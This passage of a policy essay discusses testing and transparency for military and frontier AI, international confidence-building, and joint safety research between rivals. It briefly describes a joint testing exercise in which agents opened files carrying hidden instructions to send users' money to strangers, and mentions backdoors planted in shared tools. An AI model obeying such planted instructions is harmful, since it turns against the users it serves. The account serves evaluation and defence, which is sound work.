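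A broken promise still gives critics something to cite. Allies that endorsed the Declaration can ask Washington how the 30-day rule fits with its promise of "rigorous" testing, though this helps only if they ask. Horowitz and Scharre also note that a state that keeps its own promise loses nothing if a rival's promise is empty. This is nearly true of testing, because proper trials improve a state's weapons whatever other states do, but the state does lose if it delays a system because it believed the rival.

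Another objection is that too much emphasis on testing discourages experimentation. Accidents are part of developing new weapons, and officials who fear blame for them may stop trying anything unfamiliar. Horowitz and Scharre answer that developers find accident risks by experimenting, so safety and experimentation need not conflict, provided officials do not use safety as an excuse for inaction. ARI's *The New Iron Triangle* similarly argues that certifying reliability does not hinder military capability, because it ensures that the capability works when troops need it.

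These answers are less convincing for the thousands of failure-free test runs needed to prove that a finished system rarely fails, because engineers learn little from them. Requiring those runs from every prototype would discourage experimentation, but a standard that applied only when a system was about to reach troops would leave developers free to try things. Horowitz and Scharre accept that even that delay becomes harder to justify in wartime.

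Vague agreements may also make better ones harder to reach. Horowitz and Scharre feared that a broad code of conduct could weaken momentum for specific measures, or lead states unhappy with it to start rival negotiations, as happened with rules for cyberspace. Military AI now has the Declaration, the REAIM summits and the UN process. RSIS sees the UN resolutions as complementing the summits, since the same two countries sponsor both. It thinks any future summit should work on putting existing principles into practice instead of writing another text.

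### Whether any promise has changed a test

Public commitments have clearly influenced other documents. Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's paragraph on bias to the Pentagon's 2020 principles and compare it with NATO's wording. The Declaration's paragraph on testing closely follows the principle of reliability. This repetition could be an early stage of a norm, but officials in different capitals could also be copying each other.

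There is much less evidence that a promise led anyone to run a trial they would otherwise have skipped. The American case cannot easily provide it, because the United States based the Declaration on its existing practices. Its directive on autonomous weapons had required realistic testing since 2012. The British case looks more promising, because Britain endorsed the Declaration in 2023 and published a detailed testing policy the next year, but it had already adopted its own principle of reliability for military AI in 2022. Better evidence would come from a state that wrote its first rules on testing AI after endorsing the Declaration.

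The most discouraging evidence is the cuts to DOT&E, which came 18 months after the United States had persuaded dozens of countries to endorse rigorous testing in the Declaration. When Warren and Norcross challenged the cuts, they accused the department of breaking a funding law. Testers recovered some of their positions, but there is no sign that the Declaration helped. If such commitments do protect testing, the evidence is probably in internal memos, which might show an official keeping a trial on the schedule by pointing out that the government had promised to run it.

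## Openness about how testing is done

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed that states publish their rules for testing military AI. A rival would learn more from these rules than from a promise to be careful. The state would say who tests a system, at what stages, and who can stop it from reaching troops. It would keep secret the test results of particular systems and the technical details of how they work. For example, a rival might learn that ordinary crews must operate a radar classifier under jamming for ten months before an independent official approves it, but not how often the classifier mistook an airliner for a missile.

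A state can disclose how it does its testing without negotiating with other states. The United States already discloses a good deal. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual, its directive on autonomous weapons and the law on DOT&E are all public, as is the January 2026 memorandum that lets officials waive any requirement not set by statute.

### How legal reviews of weapons work

Horowitz and Scharre compared their proposal to how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine, for each new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use. The United States has not joined that treaty, but Pentagon policy has required similar reviews since 1974. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) described its reviews in reply to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)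 and said it generally tries to publish such information "in the interests of transparency".

The U.S. military makes public which lawyers review weapons for each service and what they ask, but it does not share the finished reviews. The lawyers consider whether a weapon would cause needless injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned class. The Navy's public rules also list the evidence its lawyers must receive, including the weapon's accuracy compared with similar weapons, its effects on the human body, and any test data.

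*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collects descriptions of the review process from nine states, partly to build confidence between governments. They show how much power the reviewers have. Belgium's commission only advises the chief of defence, though its advice usually prevails. In the Netherlands, the defence minister's decision binds all the armed forces. Both countries show the reviews only to officials who need them.

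The Dutch also disclosed that their reviewers had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. A rival can tell from this that the reviewers don't approve weapons automatically, but not which weapons had problems. A defence ministry could similarly report how many AI systems its testers delayed, restricted or rejected each year.

Some governments have compared their procedures for reviewing weapons. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes a forum at which fourteen states discussed theirs. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the treaty provision, reported that several states supported exchanging procedures as a step towards common standards.

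But the example has spread slowly. Forty years after the treaty, Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that very few states were known to have a formal review process. Openness about testing may spread even more slowly, because states have no equivalent treaty duty to test how well their weapons work. The Pentagon told SIPRI that it tests weapons as a matter of prudent military practice, not generally because it thinks international law requires testing.

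### What a rival learns

Governments can disclose their testing process, the results for a particular system, or what the system can do. For a radar classifier, these might look like this:

| Disclosure | Example | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Crews must use it for ten months, in snow and under jamming, before an independent director approves it | How soon it could enter service if the state follows its rules, and who could stop it |
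| Results | It misread 4 of 3,000 tracks, 3 of them in snow | How close it is to being ready, whether testers look for faults, and what weather to attack in |
| Capability | It can follow 400 aircraft and classify each in two seconds | How far ahead or behind its own engineers are |

Test results are the best evidence that a state tests its systems, but they are useful to an attacker. Publishing only yearly totals of delayed or rejected systems would avoid much of this problem because the totals would not identify which systems are weak.

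In the race models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, knowing a rival's capability can lead competitors to take more risks. Knowing a rival's safety effort might lead them to take fewer, depending on why they are hurrying. A state that fears being beaten can slow down when it learns that its rival is running full trials, but a state that wants to win may see a chance to get ahead.

If the trailing team in the two-team race learns that the leader has taken more care than its lead allows, it can gain by taking less care itself and overtaking the leader. Openness about safety is therefore more useful between states that mainly fear each other than between states that both want to dominate.

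In the online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. If governments behave similarly, a state that shows its rival careful testing could encourage the rival to test carefully too, but revealing careless testing could make the race worse.

### When openness reassures and when it alarms

The air-defence commander, for example, will run eight more months of trials only if she thinks the enemy has less than a 37.5% chance of fielding a similar system in that time. The enemy's prototype has just arrived at a test range, where the enemy's published rules require ten months of operational testing. If the enemy follows those rules, its system can't enter service before her trials end. If it ignores them, she thinks the system has a 50% chance of entering service by then.

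Her overall estimate is 50% multiplied by the chance that the enemy ignores its own rules, so she runs the trials if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the enemy will follow them. This threshold is low, but it rises if she thinks only a government in a great hurry would break its own rules. If such a government would have an 80% chance of fielding the system in time, she needs to be at least 53% confident that the enemy will comply.

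Now suppose the enemy publishes its test results to prove how careful it is. Its system has completed 3,000 trials without a failure, including trials in snow and with ordinary crews. The commander learns that the enemy has almost finished testing, so she raises her estimate to 80% and fields her own system at once, without testing it in snow. The enemy's truthful account of its thorough testing has led her side to test less.

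Publishing a process can also alarm rivals if the process is short. A Chinese planner who reads the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models learns that the United States intends to field several of them in the time eight months of trials would take, which gives him a reason to hurry.

### The test reports that the Pentagon withdrew

For many years the United States was more open than Horowitz and Scharre's proposal required, because DOT&E published an unclassified annual report on how major weapons had performed in tests. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, reports that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Official access now requires a military identity card,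 which the Pentagon issues after an FBI background check.

The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. One sentence about a radar's trouble in heavy rain may not reveal much, but an AI model could read 25 years of reports and find a weakness that several radars share.

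This is a plausible reason to be careful about future reports, but a weaker reason to withdraw old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. On 17 August, POGO found that anyone who knew the exact addresses could still open many of the files on the Pentagon's website, and it has since published copies itself.

The removal may also be illegal. Senator Warren and Representative Norcross pointed out in their August letter that the law lets DOT&E put sensitive findings in a restricted report only if it also gives Congress a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". POGO cites a second law that requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website, and doubts that security concerns can override either law.

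Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to explain by 26 August the analysis behind their removal. On 31 August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) described the collection as still restricted to people with the card. A defence official asked by Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether future reports would be public. Whether the next annual report is made public should therefore reveal more about the Pentagon's intentions than what happens to the old ones.

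The Pentagon has kept these reports off its website before. Tom Christie, who ran DOT&E from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". The public could still get printed copies at that time. The Biden administration also tried to restrict the reports but gave up after a public backlash.

In July 2026 the Pentagon also blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter, the first time in two decades of such reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). The Pentagon said the entire report was controlled information.

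Horowitz and Scharre's proposal allows a state to keep test results secret, and the Pentagon's testing rules are still public. But the annual reports were some of the best public evidence that anyone followed those rules. A Chinese analyst could read in them that American testers had found and reported faults. That analyst can now read that the office has lost most of its staff and that its findings are restricted, and might reasonably conclude that the United States is testing less than it actually is.

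Losing public access to the reports after 25 years may matter less than it seems. Winslow Wheeler, a former budget analyst for Congress, told Responsible Statecraft that recent reports had already stopped making clear which weapons did well and which did badly. Congress can still receive the reports, but voters have less chance to find out why it funds or rejects a weapon.

### What AI companies disclose

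Most developers of general-purpose AI are companies, so governments need their help to be open about how such models are tested. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for these models, with participants from companies, universities and government. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reported the measures that participants identified:

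- hotlines for use in a crisis
- sharing information about incidents
- published reports on models, often called system cards
- marks or records that show where AI-generated content came from
- joint exercises, including attempts to make models misbehave
- sharing datasets and evaluations

A system card describes what a model is for, where it fails, and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave. A developer can publish one without giving readers access to the model or revealing how to build it. Shoker and colleagues suggest that cards for military uses should also warn how people might rely on the system too much. Such warnings could help outsiders interpret an accident. In 2021 a UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon, and the resulting controversy showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell what a person decided and what the machine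 did.

Outsiders also have trouble checking system cards. Many cards describe a model before its developer has finished training it to behave safely, but the public can use only the finished version, so someone who repeats the tests may get different results even if the card is accurate. In a military rivalry, a developer might also exaggerate a model's abilities to frighten an opponent or understate them to hide an advantage. Shoker and colleagues therefore recommend combining the cards with joint testing.

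Incident reports show how systems fail in use. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship off Singapore, killing ten sailors, partly because the settings of new touchscreen controls confused the crew. Another navy could use a report on that accident to check its own controls, even if it learned nothing else about the ship. Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but in 2023 they consisted mainly of press investigations. Workshop participants suggested a similar database for incidents that affect international security.

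They did not settle what should count as an incident. A model that shows an unexpected ability to design a dangerous pathogen may have harmed nobody, and a model used to produce a flood of propaganda may be working as its developer intended. They also left open why a company would report its own failures, and how others could trust the report without seeing trade secrets or users' data. Other industries have partial answers, such as removing names or sending reports to a trusted third party. The United States and China will face the same questions if they use the channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September 2026.

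Governments can withdraw civilian information as easily as military reports. On 5 May 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test new models for security flaws before release. The department later removed the details from its website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The announcement covered who would test the models and when, the kind of information Horowitz and Scharre thought a state could safely publish.

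### Laws that require disclosure

Frontier developers no longer decide entirely for themselves what to disclose. The European Union and California have laws in force, and New York's will follow in January 2027:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Information about testing | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Mostly goes to regulators | Report without undue delay |
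| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public safety framework, and a public report with each new model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Public safety framework and model reports | Report within 72 hours |

California's law requires the most public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Google and xAI, which in 2025 published safety reports weeks after releasing their models, would now risk a fine in California if they did the same. But developers can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, so readers may not be able to judge how thorough a test was.

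Europe's regulators can demand more detail, including evaluation results, but the public sees less of it. This confidentiality may be appropriate for test results that would help an attacker, but it does little to reassure a foreign government, which has to trust the European Commission's AI Office to notice and act on poor testing. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, whereas the two American laws are mainly about disclosure.

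California's incident-reporting rules offer a compromise. Developers report privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027. Like the Dutch statement that few weapons pass without conditions, the summaries could show that the reporting system finds problems but hide from attackers which model has them.

Under these laws, a rival would not learn how an armed force tested a model before using it. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the American laws apply to developers. When the Pentagon put Claude into its targeting platform, Anthropic's published tests could help a reader understand the model, but could not show whether anyone had tried it with tired crews and incomplete radar data.

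### Whether anyone followed the process

Outsiders who read a description of a testing process usually can't confirm that anyone followed it. The V-22 Osprey program, for example, skipped most of the planned tests of one dangerous condition, so someone who had read only the test plan would have thought the aircraft much better tested than it was.

A government can make its published testing process more believable by also publishing the exceptions. If it reported each time an official waived a test, with the system's name removed where necessary, outsiders could see how often this happened. If it reported no waivers, they still couldn't tell whether there had been none or whether officials had failed to report them.

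States could also invite foreign officers to watch some tests, as they already do for military exercises. The visitors would know that the tests they watched had happened, but the host would choose which tests to show them. For example, it could show them a well-prepared trial in clear weather, then cancel the trials in snow after they left.

If a state published more detail about its testing, others could more easily tell whether testers had done their work, but a rival could also learn how to test. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper therefore suggests describing the bureaucratic steps while leaving out technical methods. However, those steps are the part a government can most easily publish without following.

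Evidence from people outside the chain of command is harder for a government to stage. GAO (2026) published findings about DOT&E that embarrassed the Pentagon, and a Chinese analyst has good reason to take them more seriously than the Pentagon's promotional material. China has no public auditor of this kind, so American officials have to rely mostly on intelligence to learn whether China follows its own testing rules.

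## Shared civilian safety research, and whether to help a rival

Scientists from rival countries can work together on better testing without either government opening its test ranges. Civilian researchers already study many of the problems that slow military testing, such as how closely a simulation has to match the real world and whether one AI model can grade another's answers. Horowitz and Scharre proposed joint work on AI safety as a modest step in their 2021 CNAS paper. They thought more countries might join because safety is a shared interest.

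Better methods can make a test quicker, which weakens the case for skipping it. The air-defence commander, for example, runs eight more months of trials only if she puts the chance of the enemy fielding a similar system in that time below 37.5%. Suppose a simulator from a joint civilian project lets her testers find the same faults in four months, which halves the harm from being late. She now runs the trials as long as she puts the chance of the enemy fielding its system during them below 75%. That chance also falls, because the enemy has less time to finish first. If it was 50% over eight months, and equally likely in any month, it is 25% over four.

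A quicker test helps only if lack of time was the obstacle. Testers had found Patriot's classification errors before the 2003 war, but the Army did not fix them.

Horowitz and Scharre also hoped that joint research would lead to wider cooperation. An engineer who has worked with foreign colleagues knows whom to ask when one of their systems does something alarming. But the civilians who write papers together rarely test weapons.

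### What the Cold War rivals shared

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews visited each other in orbit. Engineers from the two countries had spent about three years making this possible. They designed a docking mechanism that both craft could use, and an airlock between the cabins, because the Apollo crew breathed nearly pure oxygen at low pressure and the Soyuz crew breathed ordinary air.

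The engineers could keep most of their secrets because they had to agree only on the parts where the two spacecraft met. Research on AI testing has no such natural boundary. The mission also did little to protect later cooperation. Relations worsened within a few years, and American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

In the early 1960s, the United States also helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer by sharing basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without authorization from setting off a weapon (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both countries could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

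When China asked for similar help in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American warheads. By then, engineers had built the locks much deeper into the weapons. Safety technology can therefore become harder to share as it improves.

A lock of this kind does not make a warhead more accurate or powerful, but better tests of an AI weapon would usually make the weapon more effective. This difference weakens the nuclear case as a precedent. The precedent fits best where the shared knowledge only prevents a weapon from firing when it should not.

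Friendly contacts do not protect cooperation from politics either. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed the official work. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026.

### Governments that test together

The main example of governments sharing testing research is a network that the United States founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best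 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

China is not a member of the network, and the American government does not present the network as a way to reach China. *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, says the institute takes part to promote practices that "counter authoritarian influence", among other aims.

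The members have run three joint testing exercises. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first as a proof of concept in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the testing of one model. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

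The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, included every member except the United States. It tested AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 150 basic tasks on fraud and leaks of private information, which the institutes translated from English into eight other languages. Some were plainly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the agent opened a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Others were ordinary requests with a trap, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which included a password. All the tools were simulated, so no mistake could do real damage.

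In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, and the best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The highest pass rates in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%, although the models and topics were different. The low scores also partly reflect incompetence, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it could not work its tools.

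Two other models graded the agents, and people then checked the grades. One grader's verdicts differed from the people's in about 23% of cases and the other's in about 28%, and in most languages the graders were too lenient. Some companies have shortened their testing by automating it. If the people were right, a company that relied on either of these graders would get about a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

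In a second part of the exercise, on cyberattacks, testers doubled the amount of text that each agent could read and write on a task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the agents solved almost no additional tasks. An institute testing similar models could therefore save money by using the lower limit, though more capable models might benefit more from the higher one. The testers also found that faults in the test computers had affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities.

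Sharing the work had practical advantages. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, France and South Korea tried variations of the test, and participants checked results in languages that included Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. South Korea and Singapore have also worked as a pair on a test for data leaks, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

In July 2026 the network published its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends scoring all models by the same rules, balancing the number of questions against the budget, and checking automatic graders against human judgement on a sample of answers. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps an attacker. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions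 in AI measurement* (2026), the network will look at agents next.

The network has shown that governments can divide up testing and learn from each other's mistakes, but not that any developer tests more as a result. Its members also had little reason to fear each other, so their experience is weak evidence about what the United States and China could do together.

### Scientists who work with China

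Researchers have cooperated across that divide much more than governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

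Scientists from both countries have also agreed on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combines existing research agendas and was revised after several rounds of comments. It groups the priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

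A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The update added a fourth group of priorities, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

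Bengio and colleagues argue that much safety research is an "area of mutual interest", and that competitors lose little by sharing it. They compare AI competitors to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison suits commercial AI better than weapons, because an Airbus crash can hurt Boeing by frightening passengers, while an army may welcome the failure of its enemy's weapon.

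The Singapore documents set priorities but do not commit anyone to joint projects. They cover general-purpose AI and exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so they would also exclude a radar classifier. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

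Some of the same scientists meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial talks that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the London meeting in 2026, the participants warned that within a year, people with very little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They called on governments to coordinate against this and against the misuse of biology. Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, so the two can cooperate against them more easily than on either country's weapons.

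All four founders also serve on the Singapore steering committee, so the contacts these projects build may be close but limited to a small group. Some members can reach the Chinese government. Yao and Xue Lan, another committee member, help lead China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

The scientists cannot remove the political obstacles themselves. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua, supports practical cooperation alongside competition. In the Chinese version, also published by Tsinghua CISS, Xiao writes that experts have discussed many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle is now political. For example, new sanctions just before the official talks could spoil them.

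### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to choose subjects for joint research. They ask whether cooperation could:

- advance the most powerful AI in general, including dangerous abilities
- help the rival more than it helps one's own side
- reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

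They then apply these questions to four kinds of research:

| Research | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about an AI system | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors might learn how a data centre protects itself, or a partner might build a way to cheat into the checking tool |
| Protocols, or agreed procedures | A common definition of an AI incident | A country might push for standards that favour its own companies |
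| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner might tamper with them or use them to build something harmful |
| Evaluations | A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The test might reveal secrets or show a rival how to get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier subjects. Verification can often be limited to confirming what the other side has already claimed, and protocols mostly codify what everyone knows. Partners can also reduce the danger of backdoors by developing tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

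This ranking covers only the risks and leaves the benefits to later research. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to protect testing. A common definition of an incident would not shorten the commander's trials. Quicker tests would come mainly from research on evaluations and simulators, which Bucknall and colleagues place in the harder categories. They do not advise against cooperating in these areas, and some of the work looks fairly safe, such as software for running tests or research on why test scores are unreliable.

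### Whether a rival's reliable weapons are worse than its unreliable ones

Like the other remedies, joint research could make a rival's weapons work better. Horowitz and Scharre suggested limiting the scope of the research for this reason, but left open how a state should weigh the danger of a rival's faulty weapons against the danger of its reliable ones.

A simple comparison can show what the answer depends on. Sharing makes sense if the expected harm it avoids from accidents is greater than the expected harm it adds in war:

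cut in accident risk × loss from an accident > chance of war × added loss in war.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that sharing a testing method would cut the chance of a serious accident with the rival's system by 3 percentage points, and that such an accident would do 1,000 units of harm to the sharing state. Sharing would then avoid 30 units of expected harm. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of war, in which the rival's more reliable weapons would do an extra 400 units of harm to the sharing state. Sharing would then add 20 units of expected harm, which is less than the 30 it avoids, so the state should share.

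The answer reverses if the chance of war is above 7.5%. It also reverses if the added loss in war is more than 600, or if sharing cuts the accident risk by less than 2 points. Other assumptions matter too:

| Change to the example | Harm avoided | Harm added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | Share |
| The chance of war is 10% | 30 | 40 | Withhold |
| Most victims of an accident would be the rival's own people, so it would cost the sharing state only 400 | 12 | 20 | Withhold |
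| There is an even chance that the rival will use the method only to improve performance | 15 | 20 | Withhold |
| One accident in ten would start a war costing 20,000 | 90 | About 20 | Share |
| Better weapons make the rival bolder, raising the chance of such a war by half a point | 30 | About 120 | Withhold |

The last two rows have by far the largest effects. A small change in the chance of war can outweigh everything else, because a war does so much more harm than an accident or a somewhat better enemy weapon. It is also the quantity analysts know least about. Reliable weapons might make a government more willing to attack, or they might make it calmer in a crisis because it trusts its own warnings.

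The chances of an accident and of war also have to cover the same period. If the 3-point cut in accident risk is over a weapon's ten-year life, but the 5% chance of war is for a single year, the chance of war over the ten years is about 40%. The expected harm added is then 160, and sharing looks like a bad mistake.

A common argument for sharing is that the rival will discover the method anyway. This makes the decision less important but does not change which choice is better. If the rival has a 90% chance of finding the method at the same time without help, the comparison becomes 3 against 2 instead of 30 against 20.

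A rival may also use more weapons if they are safer, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, where a partial improvement in safety could make disaster more likely. If better testing cuts the accident risk from 6% to 3% and the rival then fields twice as many weapons, the risk returns to about 6%. The state that shared the research is then no safer from accidents, and it faces twice as many reliable weapons.

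Joint research also improves the weapons of the state that shares. That state would have fewer accidents, and its better weapons would offset some of the added loss in war. The size of the offset depends on which state learns more. Chinese defence experts have written about their difficulties with military data and testing, so China might learn more from the United States than the reverse. That would mean a larger drop in Chinese accidents and a larger gain in Chinese strength.

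Even in war, a state can benefit from some improvements in its enemy's weapons. If the enemy's air-defence system gets better at recognizing airliners, fewer neutral passengers die and the war is less likely to spread to other countries. But the state is worse off if the system gets better at recognizing missiles, because it will shoot down more of the state's own.

These points suggest that whether to help a rival depends on the system. The case for helping is strongest for systems whose failures could start a war or kill outsiders, such as nuclear early warning and air defence near airline routes. It is weakest for a system like an automatic gun that sometimes jams, because the fault mainly harms the rival's own troops and benefits its enemies.

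### What to share

Governments can weaken the objection by sharing research that prevents dangerous mistakes but adds little to fighting power. For air defence, they could pool recorded radar tracks of airliners, including flights in snow and with faulty transponders. Each country could use these to check how often its own system mistakes an airliner for a threat, without learning how another's missiles look on radar. Sharing the tracks would still carry some risk, because a rival that worried less about hitting airliners might set its system to fire more readily.

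For general-purpose AI, the safest things to share include definitions of incidents, methods for checking a developer's claims, software for running tests, and tests in many languages. Much of this is already public. Britain and Singapore, for example, have released the testing software that the network used in its first exercise.

Sharing the details of tests for dangerous abilities needs more care. Test questions about making a pathogen could guide someone who wanted to make one, and a list of successful ways around a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute recommends publishing the purpose and method of an evaluation but withholding this kind of sensitive test data.

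The line is hardest to draw for methods that work on almost any task. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Bucknall and colleagues mention it as a safety technique that also improves performance. Another is the instruction to "think step by step", which testers can use to find out what a model can do. It improved models' results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products.

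A tester who doesn't know the techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities may wrongly declare it harmless, so withholding them makes tests worse. Bucknall and colleagues warned in 2025 that sharing these techniques with a rival could be particularly sensitive. The network's public guidance of 2026 nevertheless includes general advice on them, which anyone in China can read. Its members evidently thought better testing was worth helping a rival, at least with general advice.

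The network's test of agents shows how closely safety and ability can be linked. On tasks with a hidden harmful instruction, an agent failed if it carried out any part of that instruction or refused the user's harmless request. Improving that score would make an assistant safer, and would also make it more reliable for an armed force when an enemy tried to deceive it.

Existing controls on research do not settle such cases. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities check foreign partners against sanctions lists and ask about military links, but that few of the rules deal with the particular features of a technology. Checking partners would also do little to control published research. If a civilian team published a good way to tell whether simulated snow resembles real snow, makers of self-driving cars could test more cheaply, and so could the engineers of an enemy's air-defence radar.

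## Rules that bind every competitor

A better testing method helps only if people use it, and a rival can still gain ground by skipping the tests. Some people therefore think governments should require every competitor to test, so that nobody falls behind by testing. The heads of several AI companies now say this about their own industry. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that only a law could make every company comply (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

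### How a common minimum works

Suppose two companies finish similar models in the same week, and outside evaluators want ten weeks to test each one. A company that waits alone loses $200 million in sales to its rival. If both wait, neither can take the other's customers, and each loses perhaps $30 million because its sales start later. A law requiring the ten weeks therefore cuts each company's cost of testing from $200 million to $30 million. The law works even if neither company cares about safety, and neither has to guess whether the other will wait.

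If a foreign developer that the law does not cover can launch at once and take some of the customers, waiting might cost each of the two companies $120 million. A law relieves competitive pressure only if it covers the rivals a company fears. National laws can do this for companies whose main rivals are domestic, but armed forces mainly fear foreign rivals, which those laws do not cover.

Companies may also keep competing over whatever the law leaves open. If it requires ten weeks of testing, they can fill the time with easy tests, and if it requires an outside auditor, they can hire a lenient one. A regulator therefore has to judge the quality of the tests. It also needs penalties that are large relative to the prize, since small ones changed nothing when Han and colleagues modelled a sprint.

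### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, so that the tools would be ready if needed. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter, quoted at length in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, explains that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

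Another letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), asked AI companies in September to negotiate a pacing framework with one another, without waiting for governments, and to let third parties check it. Competitors that agree to delay products may break competition law, which is one reason to involve a government.

Amodei made the most detailed proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlined a law with five elements:

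- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.
- Further measures would slow progress at the frontier.

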